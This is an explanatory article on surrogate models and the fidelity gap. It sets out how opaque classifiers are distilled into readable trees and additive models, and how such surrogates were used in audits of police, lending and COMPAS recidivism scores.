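# Distilling opaque models into auditable surrogates, and the fidelity gap

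## What a surrogate model is and how its fidelity is measured

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The complicated model might be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, or several hundred decision trees whose votes are added up. It may predict well whether a borrower will default or whether a scan shows a tumour, but nobody can follow how it gets from the input to the answer. Other models are opaque because the company that sells them keeps the formula secret. In either case, someone who wants to check the model can build a smaller one that gives nearly the same answers, and read that instead.

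Researchers distill an opaque model, called the teacher, by training a surrogate model on its outputs. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the teacher's, and the remaining difference is the fidelity gap. The reader can examine only the surrogate, so they will miss any flaw in the teacher that the surrogate doesn't reproduce, and the surrogate's own flaws will look like the teacher's.

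### The readable models

Most surrogates are decision trees, rule lists, sparse linear models or scoring systems. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions (is the borrower's income above 30,000? has she missed a payment this year?), and each path of answers ends in a prediction. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, which the reader tries in order until one applies. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It is sparse when most of the weights are zero, so only a few inputs count. Lenders and hospitals use a simpler version called a scoring system, with small whole-number points that a clerk can add by hand.

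An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Age, for example, contributes one amount at 25 and another at 60, and a reader can plot its whole effect on a single chart. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs. Many risk models add contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because a sum can take any value but a probability p must lie between 0 and 1.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) note that the field has no agreed definition of an interpretable model, but that most researchers accept these forms as long as the number of parameters stays small. The size condition matters because no one can read a decision tree forty levels deep.

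Each form also has patterns it cannot represent. A linear model cannot fit a curve. An additive model without pair terms cannot show that debt matters only for people on low incomes. A small tree turns a smooth rise in risk into a few steps. The choice of form therefore partly determines what ends up in the fidelity gap.

### Distillation, step by step

The procedure starts with choosing inputs, which can be the teacher's training cases, fresh cases, or artificial ones. Ba and Caruana found in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the method works best with a very large set of inputs that does not overlap with the teacher's training data, because a teacher tends to partly memorise that data.

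Next, someone runs the inputs through the teacher and records the outputs. This requires query access, meaning the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, unless a record of past outputs already exists. A probability carries more information than a bare yes or no. Ba and Caruana used the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In their example, a teacher gives three possible answers the scores 10, 20 and 30 in one case, and −10, 0 and 10 in another. Both sets convert to the same probabilities, with 0.9999 on the third answer, so training a surrogate on the probabilities loses the difference between the two cases. Training on the raw scores worked better than training on any other target they tried.

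The third step is to fit the simple model to the recorded outputs. Vidal and Ferry write the task in general form. With h for the teacher and g for the surrogate, choose the g that makes

L(g, h) + λR(g)

as small as possible. L measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the teacher's, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets the price of complexity. Real outcomes appear nowhere in the formula. When an analyst distils a loan model, the record of who repaid plays no part, and the teacher's predictions stand in for it. A perfect imitation therefore makes the same mistakes as the teacher, as Ba and Caruana point out, which is just what an auditor wants from it.

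The last step is to test the surrogate on inputs that were not used to fit it. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measured fidelity on both the training inputs and new ones, because a surrogate can memorise its teacher's answers without learning the pattern behind them.

The gap comes partly from the surrogate's simplicity and partly from imperfect fitting, so it can remain even when the surrogate is as complex as the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) covers experiments in self-distillation, where the two networks share the same design, and their agreement always fell short of 100%. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports experiments on a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding machine-generated images to the distillation data raised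 fidelity in both set-ups compared, but accuracy on real test images fell in one and rose only slightly in the other.

### Where the method came from

The best-known early example is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree from a trained neural network, using the network only as an oracle that classifies cases. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data deeper in the tree, because each split divides the examples among the branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the split. It draws the value of each input from that input's distribution in the training data, then uses the network to classify the cases. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before every split.

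TREPAN also uses fidelity to select which branch to extend next. For each unfinished branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree, then extends the branch with the largest product. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions to keep them readable. A question could be compound, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?"

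On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They also predicted real outcomes better than trees that two standard programs grew directly from the data, although the advantage was not statistically significant on one data set.

A second line of work aimed more for small models than for readable ones. Ba and Caruana report that model compression, introduced in 2006, reduced large ensembles of models to single networks with a thousandth of the parameters and often the same accuracy. In their own speech experiments, a network with one hidden layer misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds when it learned from the labelled recordings. A network of similar size misidentified 21.6% when it learned from an ensemble of nine deep networks, and the ensemble itself misidentified 18.5%. In the following decade, people began calling this work distillation, and they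 now use the word for readable surrogates as well.

### Global and local surrogates

TREPAN produces a global surrogate, a single tree that approximates the network over its whole range of inputs. A local surrogate approximates the model only near a single case. The usual method, which LIME made popular, is to generate inputs close to that case, label them with the teacher, and fit a small linear model to them, giving the nearest inputs the most weight. The linear model's coefficients then serve as an explanation of the teacher's prediction for that case.

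Narrowing the range of inputs makes a model easier to imitate, since even a very curved boundary is nearly straight over a short enough distance. But the result then depends on how narrow the range is. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted linear surrogates around one input of a neural network and varied the radius. The first variable had a positive weight at the widest radius and a negative weight closer in. Two surrogates of the same model at the same point can therefore give opposite answers about whether a variable raises or lowers the score, and there is no theoretical rule for choosing between the radii.

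Herbinger and colleagues study a compromise between global and local surrogates that uses a decision tree to divide the inputs into regions and fits a separate linear model in each. Audits usually call for a global surrogate, because auditors ask how a model treats a population, and even a large collection of local explanations does not answer that.

### Explaining, auditing and replacing

People build surrogates for different purposes, and a surrogate that works for one may fail for another. The least demanding purpose is explanation, such as when a bank wants to tell staff or customers roughly how its model works. The surrogate then has to be right about the main influences on the model's output, and rare exceptions matter less.

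Auditing requires more of a surrogate, because auditors use it to find faults, such as a forbidden input that affects the score or a risk that falls where it should rise. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Annexe 3* of its guidance that surrogates can help to expose bias and overfitting, though they often miss some of the interactions between inputs. However, faults tend to occur in unusual cases, and a surrogate that fits well on average can be wrong in those cases.

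The third purpose is replacement. The organisation retires the teacher and lets the surrogate make the decisions, so people can read the model that is actually in use. The fidelity gap is then no longer a problem of evidence, and the concern is the loss of accuracy from switching models. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) measures this separately, as the difference between the two accuracies divided by their average. If the teacher is right 90% of the time and the surrogate 85%, the measure is about 0.057.

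Some researchers would not use an opaque teacher model at all. Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that an approximate surrogate adds opacity and error of its own.

### The standard measures

Take n test inputs, x₁ to xₙ, with teacher outputs h(xᵢ) and surrogate outputs g(xᵢ). For models that give a class, such as yes or no, the usual measure is the agreement rate:

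agreement = (number of inputs where g(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ)) / n

For models that output a number, the root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the difference, in the units of the output:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))² ]

R-squared compares that error with how much the teacher's outputs vary around their own mean, h̄:

R² = 1 − Σ (h(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (h(xᵢ) − h̄)²

A value of 1 is a perfect match. A surrogate that always answers with the teacher's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Correlation asks only whether the two sets of outputs rise and fall together along a straight line:

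r = Σ (g(xᵢ) − ḡ)(h(xᵢ) − h̄) / √[ Σ (g(xᵢ) − ḡ)² · Σ (h(xᵢ) − h̄)² ]

Fidelity measures can give very different results for the same surrogate. Suppose a teacher gives three patients risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and the surrogate gives half of each: 5%, 10% and 20%. The correlation is 1. If doctors treat anyone above 50%, the agreement rate is 100%, since both models put all three patients below that threshold. But the RMSE is about 13 percentage points, and R² is −0.125, meaning the surrogate does worse than always guessing the teacher's average risk.

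Papers also define fidelity differently, so a score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing the formula behind it. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an error, so lower is better. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses both R² and the mean absolute difference in log-odds.

A good general score also doesn't guarantee that the surrogate gets the specific quantity an auditor needs right. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tests surrogates for fairness audits, where the target is the difference in AUC between groups. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The surrogate's scores tracked the teacher's closely after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the AUC difference agreed with the teacher's only after roughly 500 to 750.

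### Why the inputs matter

All four measures depend on the set of inputs used to compute them. Agreement is the easiest to inflate. If a lender's model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time. On a sample where the model refused half the applicants, the same surrogate agrees with it 50% of the time.

R² depends on the spread of the teacher's outputs. If the surrogate is typically off by 5 percentage points, R² is 0.94 among people whose teacher-predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.31 where the standard deviation is 6 points. Correlation also tends to drop when the range narrows. RMSE avoids this problem, but it still varies with the share of test cases that come from regions where the surrogate fits badly.

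*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much fidelity can vary across real data. The teacher was a neural network that predicted house values in California, trained on the middle 80% of the income range, and the surrogate was a linear model. R² between the two was about 0.65 in that middle range and 0.289 for the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving less linearly there, which may well be right, though a narrower spread of outputs could also lower R². Fidelity was again about 0.65 for the richest tenth, but there the surrogate predicted real house values better than the network did, whereas in the middle range it had been clearly worse.

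Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give a more troubling, hypothetical example in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, in which two variables always move together. The teacher outputs yes when the second variable is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs yes when the first is. They agree on 100% of test cases, however many are run, even though the surrogate uses the wrong variable. If the teacher's variable were a proxy for race and the surrogate's a legitimate measure, an auditor who read the surrogate would wrongly clear the teacher. The mistake shows up only on inputs where the two variables fall on opposite sides of zero. If the variables become independent, and each is positive half the time, agreement drops to 50%.

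Lakkaraju and colleagues respond by fitting the surrogate to the worst case over a family of shifted inputs, and report that this made it more robust without reducing fidelity on the original data. TREPAN's made-up cases help for a similar reason, because it draws each input variable separately, which breaks up such pairs, but some of the resulting combinations won't match any real person.

### What 95% agreement leaves open

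Suppose a teacher model answers a yes/no question correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and a surrogate gives the same answer as the teacher in 95 of the 100. The surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the teacher was right in the five cases where they disagree.

On a yes/no question, whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If all five disagreements fall on cases that the teacher got right, the surrogate is wrong in those five as well as in the teacher's ten, and its accuracy is 85%. If all five fall on the teacher's errors, the surrogate is right in each, and its accuracy is 95%. It can land anywhere in between. (For numerical outputs the same logic holds with RMSE: the surrogate's error against real outcomes can be as large as the teacher's error plus the RMSE between the two models, or as small as the difference between them.)

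An accuracy of 95% is the best result in that range for someone who plans to deploy the surrogate, but the worst for an auditor. The teacher makes ten errors and the surrogate repeats only five, so an auditor who studies the surrogate can't see half of the teacher's errors. At a fixed rate of agreement, a more accurate surrogate reproduces fewer of the teacher's errors.

When a study reports the agreement rate and the accuracies of both teacher and surrogate, a reader can work out what fraction of the teacher's errors the surrogate does not repeat. On a yes/no task, the share of all cases in which the teacher is wrong and the surrogate is right equals half of (disagreement rate + surrogate accuracy − teacher accuracy). Dividing this share by the teacher's error rate gives the fraction. The last column below shows the result for TREPAN, using Craven and Shavlik's published figures and treating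 each task as a choice between two classes.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement | Network errors absent from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 10% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 17% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 42% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 60% |

The heart-disease and protein-coding trees differ by less than two points in agreement, but the protein-coding tree leaves out four times as large a share of its network's errors, mainly because that network made so few. Craven and Shavlik call their trees close approximations, which is fair judging by the agreement rate, but someone using the promoter tree to find its network's mistakes would have missed most of them.

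## Distill-and-Compare: auditing police and loan scores from records alone

TREPAN needs a network that will classify any made-up case. Auditors of police and lending scores seldom have that access. They may have only a file of past cases, from a public records request or a published data set, with some facts about each person, their score and what happened afterwards. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents an audit for this situation. It allows for a file that differs from the teacher's training data and lacks some of the teacher's inputs.

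The auditor builds two readable models from the file. A surrogate learns to predict the score, and an outcome model learns to predict the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Where the surrogate assigns more risk than the outcome model does, the score may be too harsh. Earlier audit methods removed or scrambled a protected attribute, such as race, and checked how the predictions changed, so the auditor had to pick the attribute in advance. Comparing two whole models can also reveal faults the auditor wasn't looking for.

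### How the comparison works

The two models have to work on the same scale, so the auditor starts by checking the score against the outcomes. At each level of the score, the auditor converts the share of people who had the outcome to log-odds. If the results lie close to a straight line, the score needs no adjustment. Chicago's police score needed adjustment because the observed risk was almost flat for scores below 350 and then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues fitted a rising curve and replaced each score with the curve's value. They suggest that the score's makers may have stretched part of the scale, or that the people in the file differ from those in the training data.

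This calibration step assumes that the score is right on the whole, so the audit can't detect an error that affects everyone equally. If a lender's model overstated every applicant's odds of default by half, calibration would remove the error before the comparison started. The audit could still find that the score overstates renters' risk relative to owners'.

The auditor then fits the surrogate and the outcome model, both of them additive models of the form

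prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where h₀ is a constant, each hᵢ is the curve for one input, and each hᵢⱼ is an optional term for a pair of inputs. The surrogate minimises the mean squared difference from the score. The outcome model predicts a yes or no, so it minimises a loss that punishes confident wrong predictions most.

Both models need the same form because the auditor is going to subtract one from the other. With sᵢ for the surrogate's curve and oᵢ for the outcome model's, the result for input i at the value x is

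difference = sᵢ(x) − oᵢ(x)

There is no obvious way to do this with two decision trees, because they may use different splits in a different order. Tan and colleagues also want the model form to be as flexible as possible while staying readable, since a poor fit in either model would itself create differences between them.

Suppose renting adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the surrogate and 0.2 in the outcome model. The difference of 0.3 means that the score raises a renter's odds of default about 1.35 times as much as the actual defaults justify. To see whether this could be chance, the auditor refits both models on many different splits of the file and measures how much the curves move. The 95% confidence interval is

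(s − o) ± 1.96 √[ Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(s, o) ]

The covariance term is the reason for fitting both models to the same people. If the standard errors of the two curves are 0.10 and 0.15 and their covariance is 0.009, the interval for the renters runs from 0.06 to 0.54, which excludes zero. If the auditor had fitted the models to separate samples, with no covariance, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.65, which includes zero. Tan and colleagues describe their variance estimate as conservative. However, each interval covers a single point on a curve, so an auditor who scans fifty ages may still find one or two differences by chance.

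### Why race and sex stay in the models

Tan and colleagues give the surrogate protected attributes even when the teacher didn't use them. A lender that drops race from its model can still produce a racially biased score, because income and education are correlated with race. Dropping race mainly makes the bias harder to find, since it is spread over the correlated inputs. If the surrogate includes race, a racial pattern that the other inputs cannot account for will appear in the race curve.

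They also treat a flat race curve as evidence about whether the teacher is biased, which I think asks too much of it.

If a lender's score depends only on postcode, and postcode is in the file, the surrogate can reproduce the score from postcode alone. Its race curve is then flat, even if Black applicants get worse scores on average because of where they live. A race curve that isn't flat is also ambiguous, because the teacher may have used race or a proxy for it that isn't in the file. An auditor should therefore also compare the groups' average scores, which doesn't require a model.

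### The test for missing inputs

Suppose a lender's model uses a borrower's other debts, but the auditor's file doesn't list them. Without them, the surrogate will predict a better score than the lender gave a heavily indebted borrower, and the outcome model will underestimate that borrower's chance of default. Tan and colleagues test for such missing information by correlating the size of the surrogate's error with the size of the outcome model's error across everyone in the file. A positive correlation suggests that the audited model used something the auditor lacks.

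Tan and colleagues computed three kinds of correlation for each score. For Stop-and-Frisk and Lending Club, every 95% interval included zero. For the Chicago score, one interval ran from 0.00 to 0.01, and the other two were just above zero, at 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers read the Chicago results as little evidence of a missing input. Only COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, had clearly positive correlations, of around 0.1.

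The test can detect a missing input only if that input both affected the score and helps predict the outcome. If a lender marked people down for something unrelated to repayment, the missing input would cause errors in the surrogate but not in the outcome model, and the correlation would stay near zero. The test would therefore miss an arbitrary penalty, which is just what an auditor would want to find. False alarms are also possible. Yes/no outcomes are hardest to predict for people whose risk is near 50%, so if the surrogate also fits those people worst, the two models' errors will rise together even when no input is missing.

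### Two checks against known answers

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings they at least partly knew. The easier case was a formula that other researchers had proposed for New York's stop-and-frisk records, to estimate whether someone the police stopped had a weapon. It gives 3 points if the officer's main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for signs of criminal activity as a secondary reason, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues scored 126,457 records from 2012 with the formula, then fitted a surrogate with 40 inputs. The surrogate recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and its coefficients for all other inputs were zero.

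This shows that the procedure works under ideal conditions. The teacher was itself a sum of separate effects, and the file contained all its inputs, so an additive surrogate could match it exactly.

The Chicago police score was a harder test, because its formula was secret. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* data set contains scores from 0 to 500 for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender, and draws on arrest data from August 2012 to July 2016. According to the city, the algorithm used eight attributes:

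- age at the latest arrest
- times the person was the victim of a shooting
- times the person was the victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in recent criminal activity

Tan and colleagues fitted the surrogate with these eight inputs and with eight others that the police said they had not used, including race and sex. The surrogate's curves were flat only for the unused inputs. The outcome model, however, gave weight to those inputs, so they held information about shootings that the score's designers had left out.

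Others reconstructed the same score by simpler means. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used a linear regression, in which the score fell by about 40 points with each decade of age, while gang affiliation had barely any effect. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age accounted for roughly 89% of the variance in scores. The agreement on the main pattern is reassuring, but it also means most of the score was easy to imitate. The gang result is a reason for caution about the 8-and-8 test, since an input that the teacher uses very lightly looks much like one that it ignores.

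Posadas also points out that the police never explained how they calculated the "trend" input, a number between −8.2 and 7.3 that strongly affects the score. A surrogate can plot this effect, but the reader still doesn't know what a person has to do to raise or lower the number.

The score may also have depended on whom people had been arrested with, which the public file doesn't record. Miles Wernick, the engineer who designed the algorithm, told South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, in 2017 that a second step adjusted scores for this. He looked up a teenager who had the maximum score of 500 despite never having been shot or arrested for violence, and attributed the score to shootings among the people arrested with him. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) conflicts with his account, since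 it describes the count of such arrests as already out of use by this version of the score. Wernick's account is more specific, and if it is right, the missing-inputs test barely detected something that determined some of the highest scores. That could easily happen if the adjustment was large for only a few people, because the test averages over everyone.

### Lending Club and the mortgage crisis

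The third audit examined Lending Club, an online lender that graded its loans on a 35-step scale from A1 to G5. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had matured, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They did not know what kind of model or inputs the company used, so they had no known answer to check their results against.

The finding came from a pair term for loan year and home ownership. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than from 2009 on. The effect reached about 0.2 in log-odds, or 22% higher odds of default, in the outcome model but was much smaller in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously and lagged behind events.

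That is plausible, but hindsight could produce the same difference, because the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had graded the loans. Even a lender with a sensible model in 2007 would look slow by that standard, so the difference doesn't show that Lending Club could have done better with what it knew.

### How closely the surrogates matched

The table gives the fidelity of four kinds of surrogate as RMSE, in points on each score's scale. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is too complicated to read, but it gives an idea of how much a readable surrogate misses. The last column is the AUC of the outcome model in its additive form with pairs.

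| Score | Scale | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest | Outcome model AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.95 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.69 |

For Chicago, the random forest's error is about 15% smaller than that of the best additive surrogate, so the score has some structure that the surrogate's curves and pairwise terms cannot express. For Lending Club, the random forest does almost no better than the additive surrogate, so a more flexible surrogate would probably not reduce the typical error of two and a half steps, or half a letter grade. The company may have used inputs that are missing from the file and that the test would not detect because they don't predict default, or its regular updates to the model may have made the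 pattern less consistent.

The AUC of 0.95 for Chicago is suspiciously high for a forecast of shootings. One of the inputs is the number of times a person has already been shot, and Tan and colleagues do not give the dates of the outcome. If the input and outcome periods overlap, the outcome model is partly predicting shootings from a count that includes them, and its curves are a poor standard for judging the score.

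### What a difference between the curves can prove

Let t be the curve that would describe the teacher correctly, and r the curve for the real outcomes. The auditor wants to know t − r, but what the method measures is

s − o = (t − r) + (s − t) − (o − r)

The term s − t is the surrogate's fidelity gap for that input, and o − r is the outcome model's error. The confidence interval covers only the part of these errors that varies from sample to sample. It does not cover misfit that persists across samples, such as a three-way interaction in the teacher that an additive model cannot represent. Using the same form for both models also helps because any misfit they share cancels out, but their misfits are not guaranteed to match.

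A difference whose interval excludes zero is good evidence that the score and the outcomes follow different patterns in this file, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Tan and colleagues list several possible causes: too few people of that kind in the data, a teacher that its makers deliberately kept simple at extreme values, a teacher of a very different form, or missing inputs that interact with the known ones. They say they cannot tell which applies without further investigation, and they present the differences as places to investigate.

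Small files make these problems worse. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits in which the auditor had only limited records. In one, a model for predicting reoffending had a true racial disparity of 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, showed a disparity against the wrong group. That audit measured only a difference in rates, which is far easier to estimate than the two sets of curves in Distill-and-Compare. Missing inputs don't affect a difference in rates if the file already contains the teacher's predictions, but Distill-and-Compare needs the inputs to fit its models.

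A surrogate may also carry little weight in court. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, examined French law and concluded that judges would give low evidential value to audits that rest on a surrogate. An audit that shows the algorithm itself breaking a precise rule is easier to use in court. The paper discusses surrogates that auditors build by querying a system with invented inputs, but a surrogate built from real records also has to generalise from examples.

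### Alternatives to the two-model comparison

Researchers have continued to distill scores they cannot query. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020), for example, includes a surrogate of COMPAS, built because COMPAS itself could not be queried. Two papers from late 2026 avoid using a surrogate, each in a different way.

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, object that a distilled surrogate is fitted to the model's predictions rather than to real outcomes. They run the teacher model to measure the effect of each input and pair of inputs, averaging over the other inputs, and then use real outcomes to select and weight those effects. They tested this on models that predict deaths after heart transplants. The drawbacks for an auditor are that the method requires query access and that the final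 model drops effects that don't help predict the outcome, which may include the teacher's faults.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an audit that needs only the kind of file Tan and colleagues had, provided the scores are predictions of the outcome or the auditor can convert them. They use part of the data to sort people into "pockets" whose members are alike in whatever predicts the outcome. On separate data, they subtract the real outcomes from the teacher's predictions in each pocket and compare demographic groups within it. There is no fidelity gap because they use the teacher's own predictions. Their confidence intervals hold for all the pockets jointly. In 15 of 17 simulations with an error planted for one group, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative grouping.

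Modenesi and colleagues also applied it to synthetic data based on a real algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, so it understated their needs. An audit against costs, including Distill-and-Compare with cost as the outcome, would have missed this. When they audited against illness, they detected no error overall, but the score underestimated illness in a third of the yearly patient records and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

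The pockets show for whom a score is wrong and by how much, but not which input raised or lowered it. To find that out, an auditor still needs something like the surrogate's curves.

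## COMPAS: reconstructions of one recidivism score that disagree

The fourth score that Tan and colleagues audited was COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. They imitated it less accurately than the other scores, relative to the length of its scale. Three other groups have tried to work out the COMPAS formula from the same county's records. The four accounts conflict on whether the formula works against Black defendants and on how much a criminal record counts. The formula is still not public, so nobody can prove any of them right.

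### The score and the Broward County file

Northpointe, now trading as equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to courts, prisons and parole boards. A questionnaire collects 137 variables about a person's criminal record, work, education, drug use and family. The two scores in dispute are the general score, which predicts any new crime, and the violence score, which predicts a new violent crime. The software converts each raw score, which can take any value, to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with those of a local population.

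The figure of 137 overstates what goes into the risk scores. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of these variables measure a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. The company's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violence score, with a separate weight w for each term:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational/educational + w₅ × history of noncompliance

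The last three terms are subscales that each combine several questionnaire items. The guide lists the items but not the weights or the rule for combining them.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the file covers people arrested in 2013 or 2014, and ProPublica tracked their later arrests to the end of March 2016. It contains each person's age, sex, race, charge and past offences, but not their questionnaire. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker added probation records and counted the items they could then compute.

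| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items computable from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | Violence | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence | 3 of 5 |
| Vocational/educational | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

Outsiders therefore have 4 of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violence score. The published inputs do not include race, so if the description is complete, any racial difference in the scores comes through age, criminal record or the questionnaire.

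### Three models fitted to the same records

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant received a higher score. It found that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants of the same sex with similar criminal records. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias and said the regression was misspecified. ProPublica stood by the result in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, arguing that scores rise faster with underlying risk for Black defendants than for white ones. Rudin and colleagues later repeated the regression on slightly different data and also got a large, statistically significant coefficient for race, so the dispute is about what that coefficient means.

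Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but it raises a risk score, and a judge who sees only "high risk" can't tell how much of the label comes from being young. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) used 4,020 cases to measure how much of the variation in the violence score each factor explained. Age alone explained 57%, and it added 48 percentage points to a model that already contained charge, criminal record, sex and race. No other factor added more than 5 points. Age and prior arrests together explained 68%, compared with 72% for the full model. For the general score, age explained 27% on its own and added 23 points to the other factors.

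Stevenson and Slobogin also report that the average 18-year-old's violence score is twice the average 40-year-old's. That ratio means little because it depends on the five points they added to make the negative raw scores positive. If the averages were 4 and 2 after adding five, adding ten instead would make them 9 and 7.

Tan and colleagues fitted their additive surrogate to the 1–10 scores of fewer than 7,000 people, and fitted a second model to data on who was rearrested. The two models agreed closely on the effects of prior offences and of age between 20 and 70, but differed on race and sex. The surrogate assigned more risk to Black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants and to men, than the rearrest data supported. Tan and colleagues caution that the rearrest data may also reflect discrimination against Black people.

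The surrogate matched COMPAS too poorly to support many conclusions. Its RMSE was 2.01 points, or 2.00 with pair terms, compared with 2.11 for a linear model and 2.02 for a random forest. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an RMSE of 2 would mean an R² of about 0.52, leaving almost half of the variation unexplained. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes lowered the RMSE only to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Since neither more data nor a more flexible model helped much, the file most likely lacks inputs that COMPAS uses. The missing-inputs test was positive, which also supports this explanation.

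### Reading the age curve from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age without modeling the other inputs. They assumed that the formula adds up separate terms, and that every term except the two age terms is zero or more. If so, the lowest score at any age should belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has the minimum on every subscale, and that score shows the effect of age alone.

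If COMPAS were linear in age, as its guide indicates, the lowest scores would fall along a straight line. They fall along a bend instead. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong, then fitted a curve to the lowest scores among 100 people with no known criminal history. Their conjecture for the general score is

- up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
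- from 49.82: −0.021 × age − 1.534

At age 20 this gives −0.056 × 20 − 0.181 = −1.30, at 40 it gives −2.28, and at 60 it gives −2.79. (The slightly different coefficients in an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), give −1.30, −2.24 and −2.80.) The score drops by about 0.98 between 20 and 40, but by only 0.51 between 40 and 60.

Their curve for the violence score drops by 1.88 between ages 18 and 40, compared with 1.09 for the general score. This fits Stevenson and Slobogin's finding that age explains far more of the violence score, though the two teams used quite different methods.

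### How a wrong age term can look like race

Suppose a score depends on age alone and follows the conjectured curve exactly. In group A, half the people are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The average age is 40 in both groups, but group A's average score is −2.05 and group B's is −2.28 because the curve bends.

An auditor now fits a regression with a linear term for age and a term for group. The line has to pass through group A's scores at ages 20 and 60, so it predicts −2.05 at age 40. Group B's actual score is 0.23 lower, and the regression can only fit it if the group term adds 0.23 for group A. The resulting fit is perfect, with an R² of 1, even though the group effect is entirely false.

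Real groups overlap far more than these, so the error would usually be smaller. Its direction depends on the ages in each group. A straight line tends to underestimate this curve at the youngest and oldest ages, so a group with many very young defendants would appear to receive a penalty.

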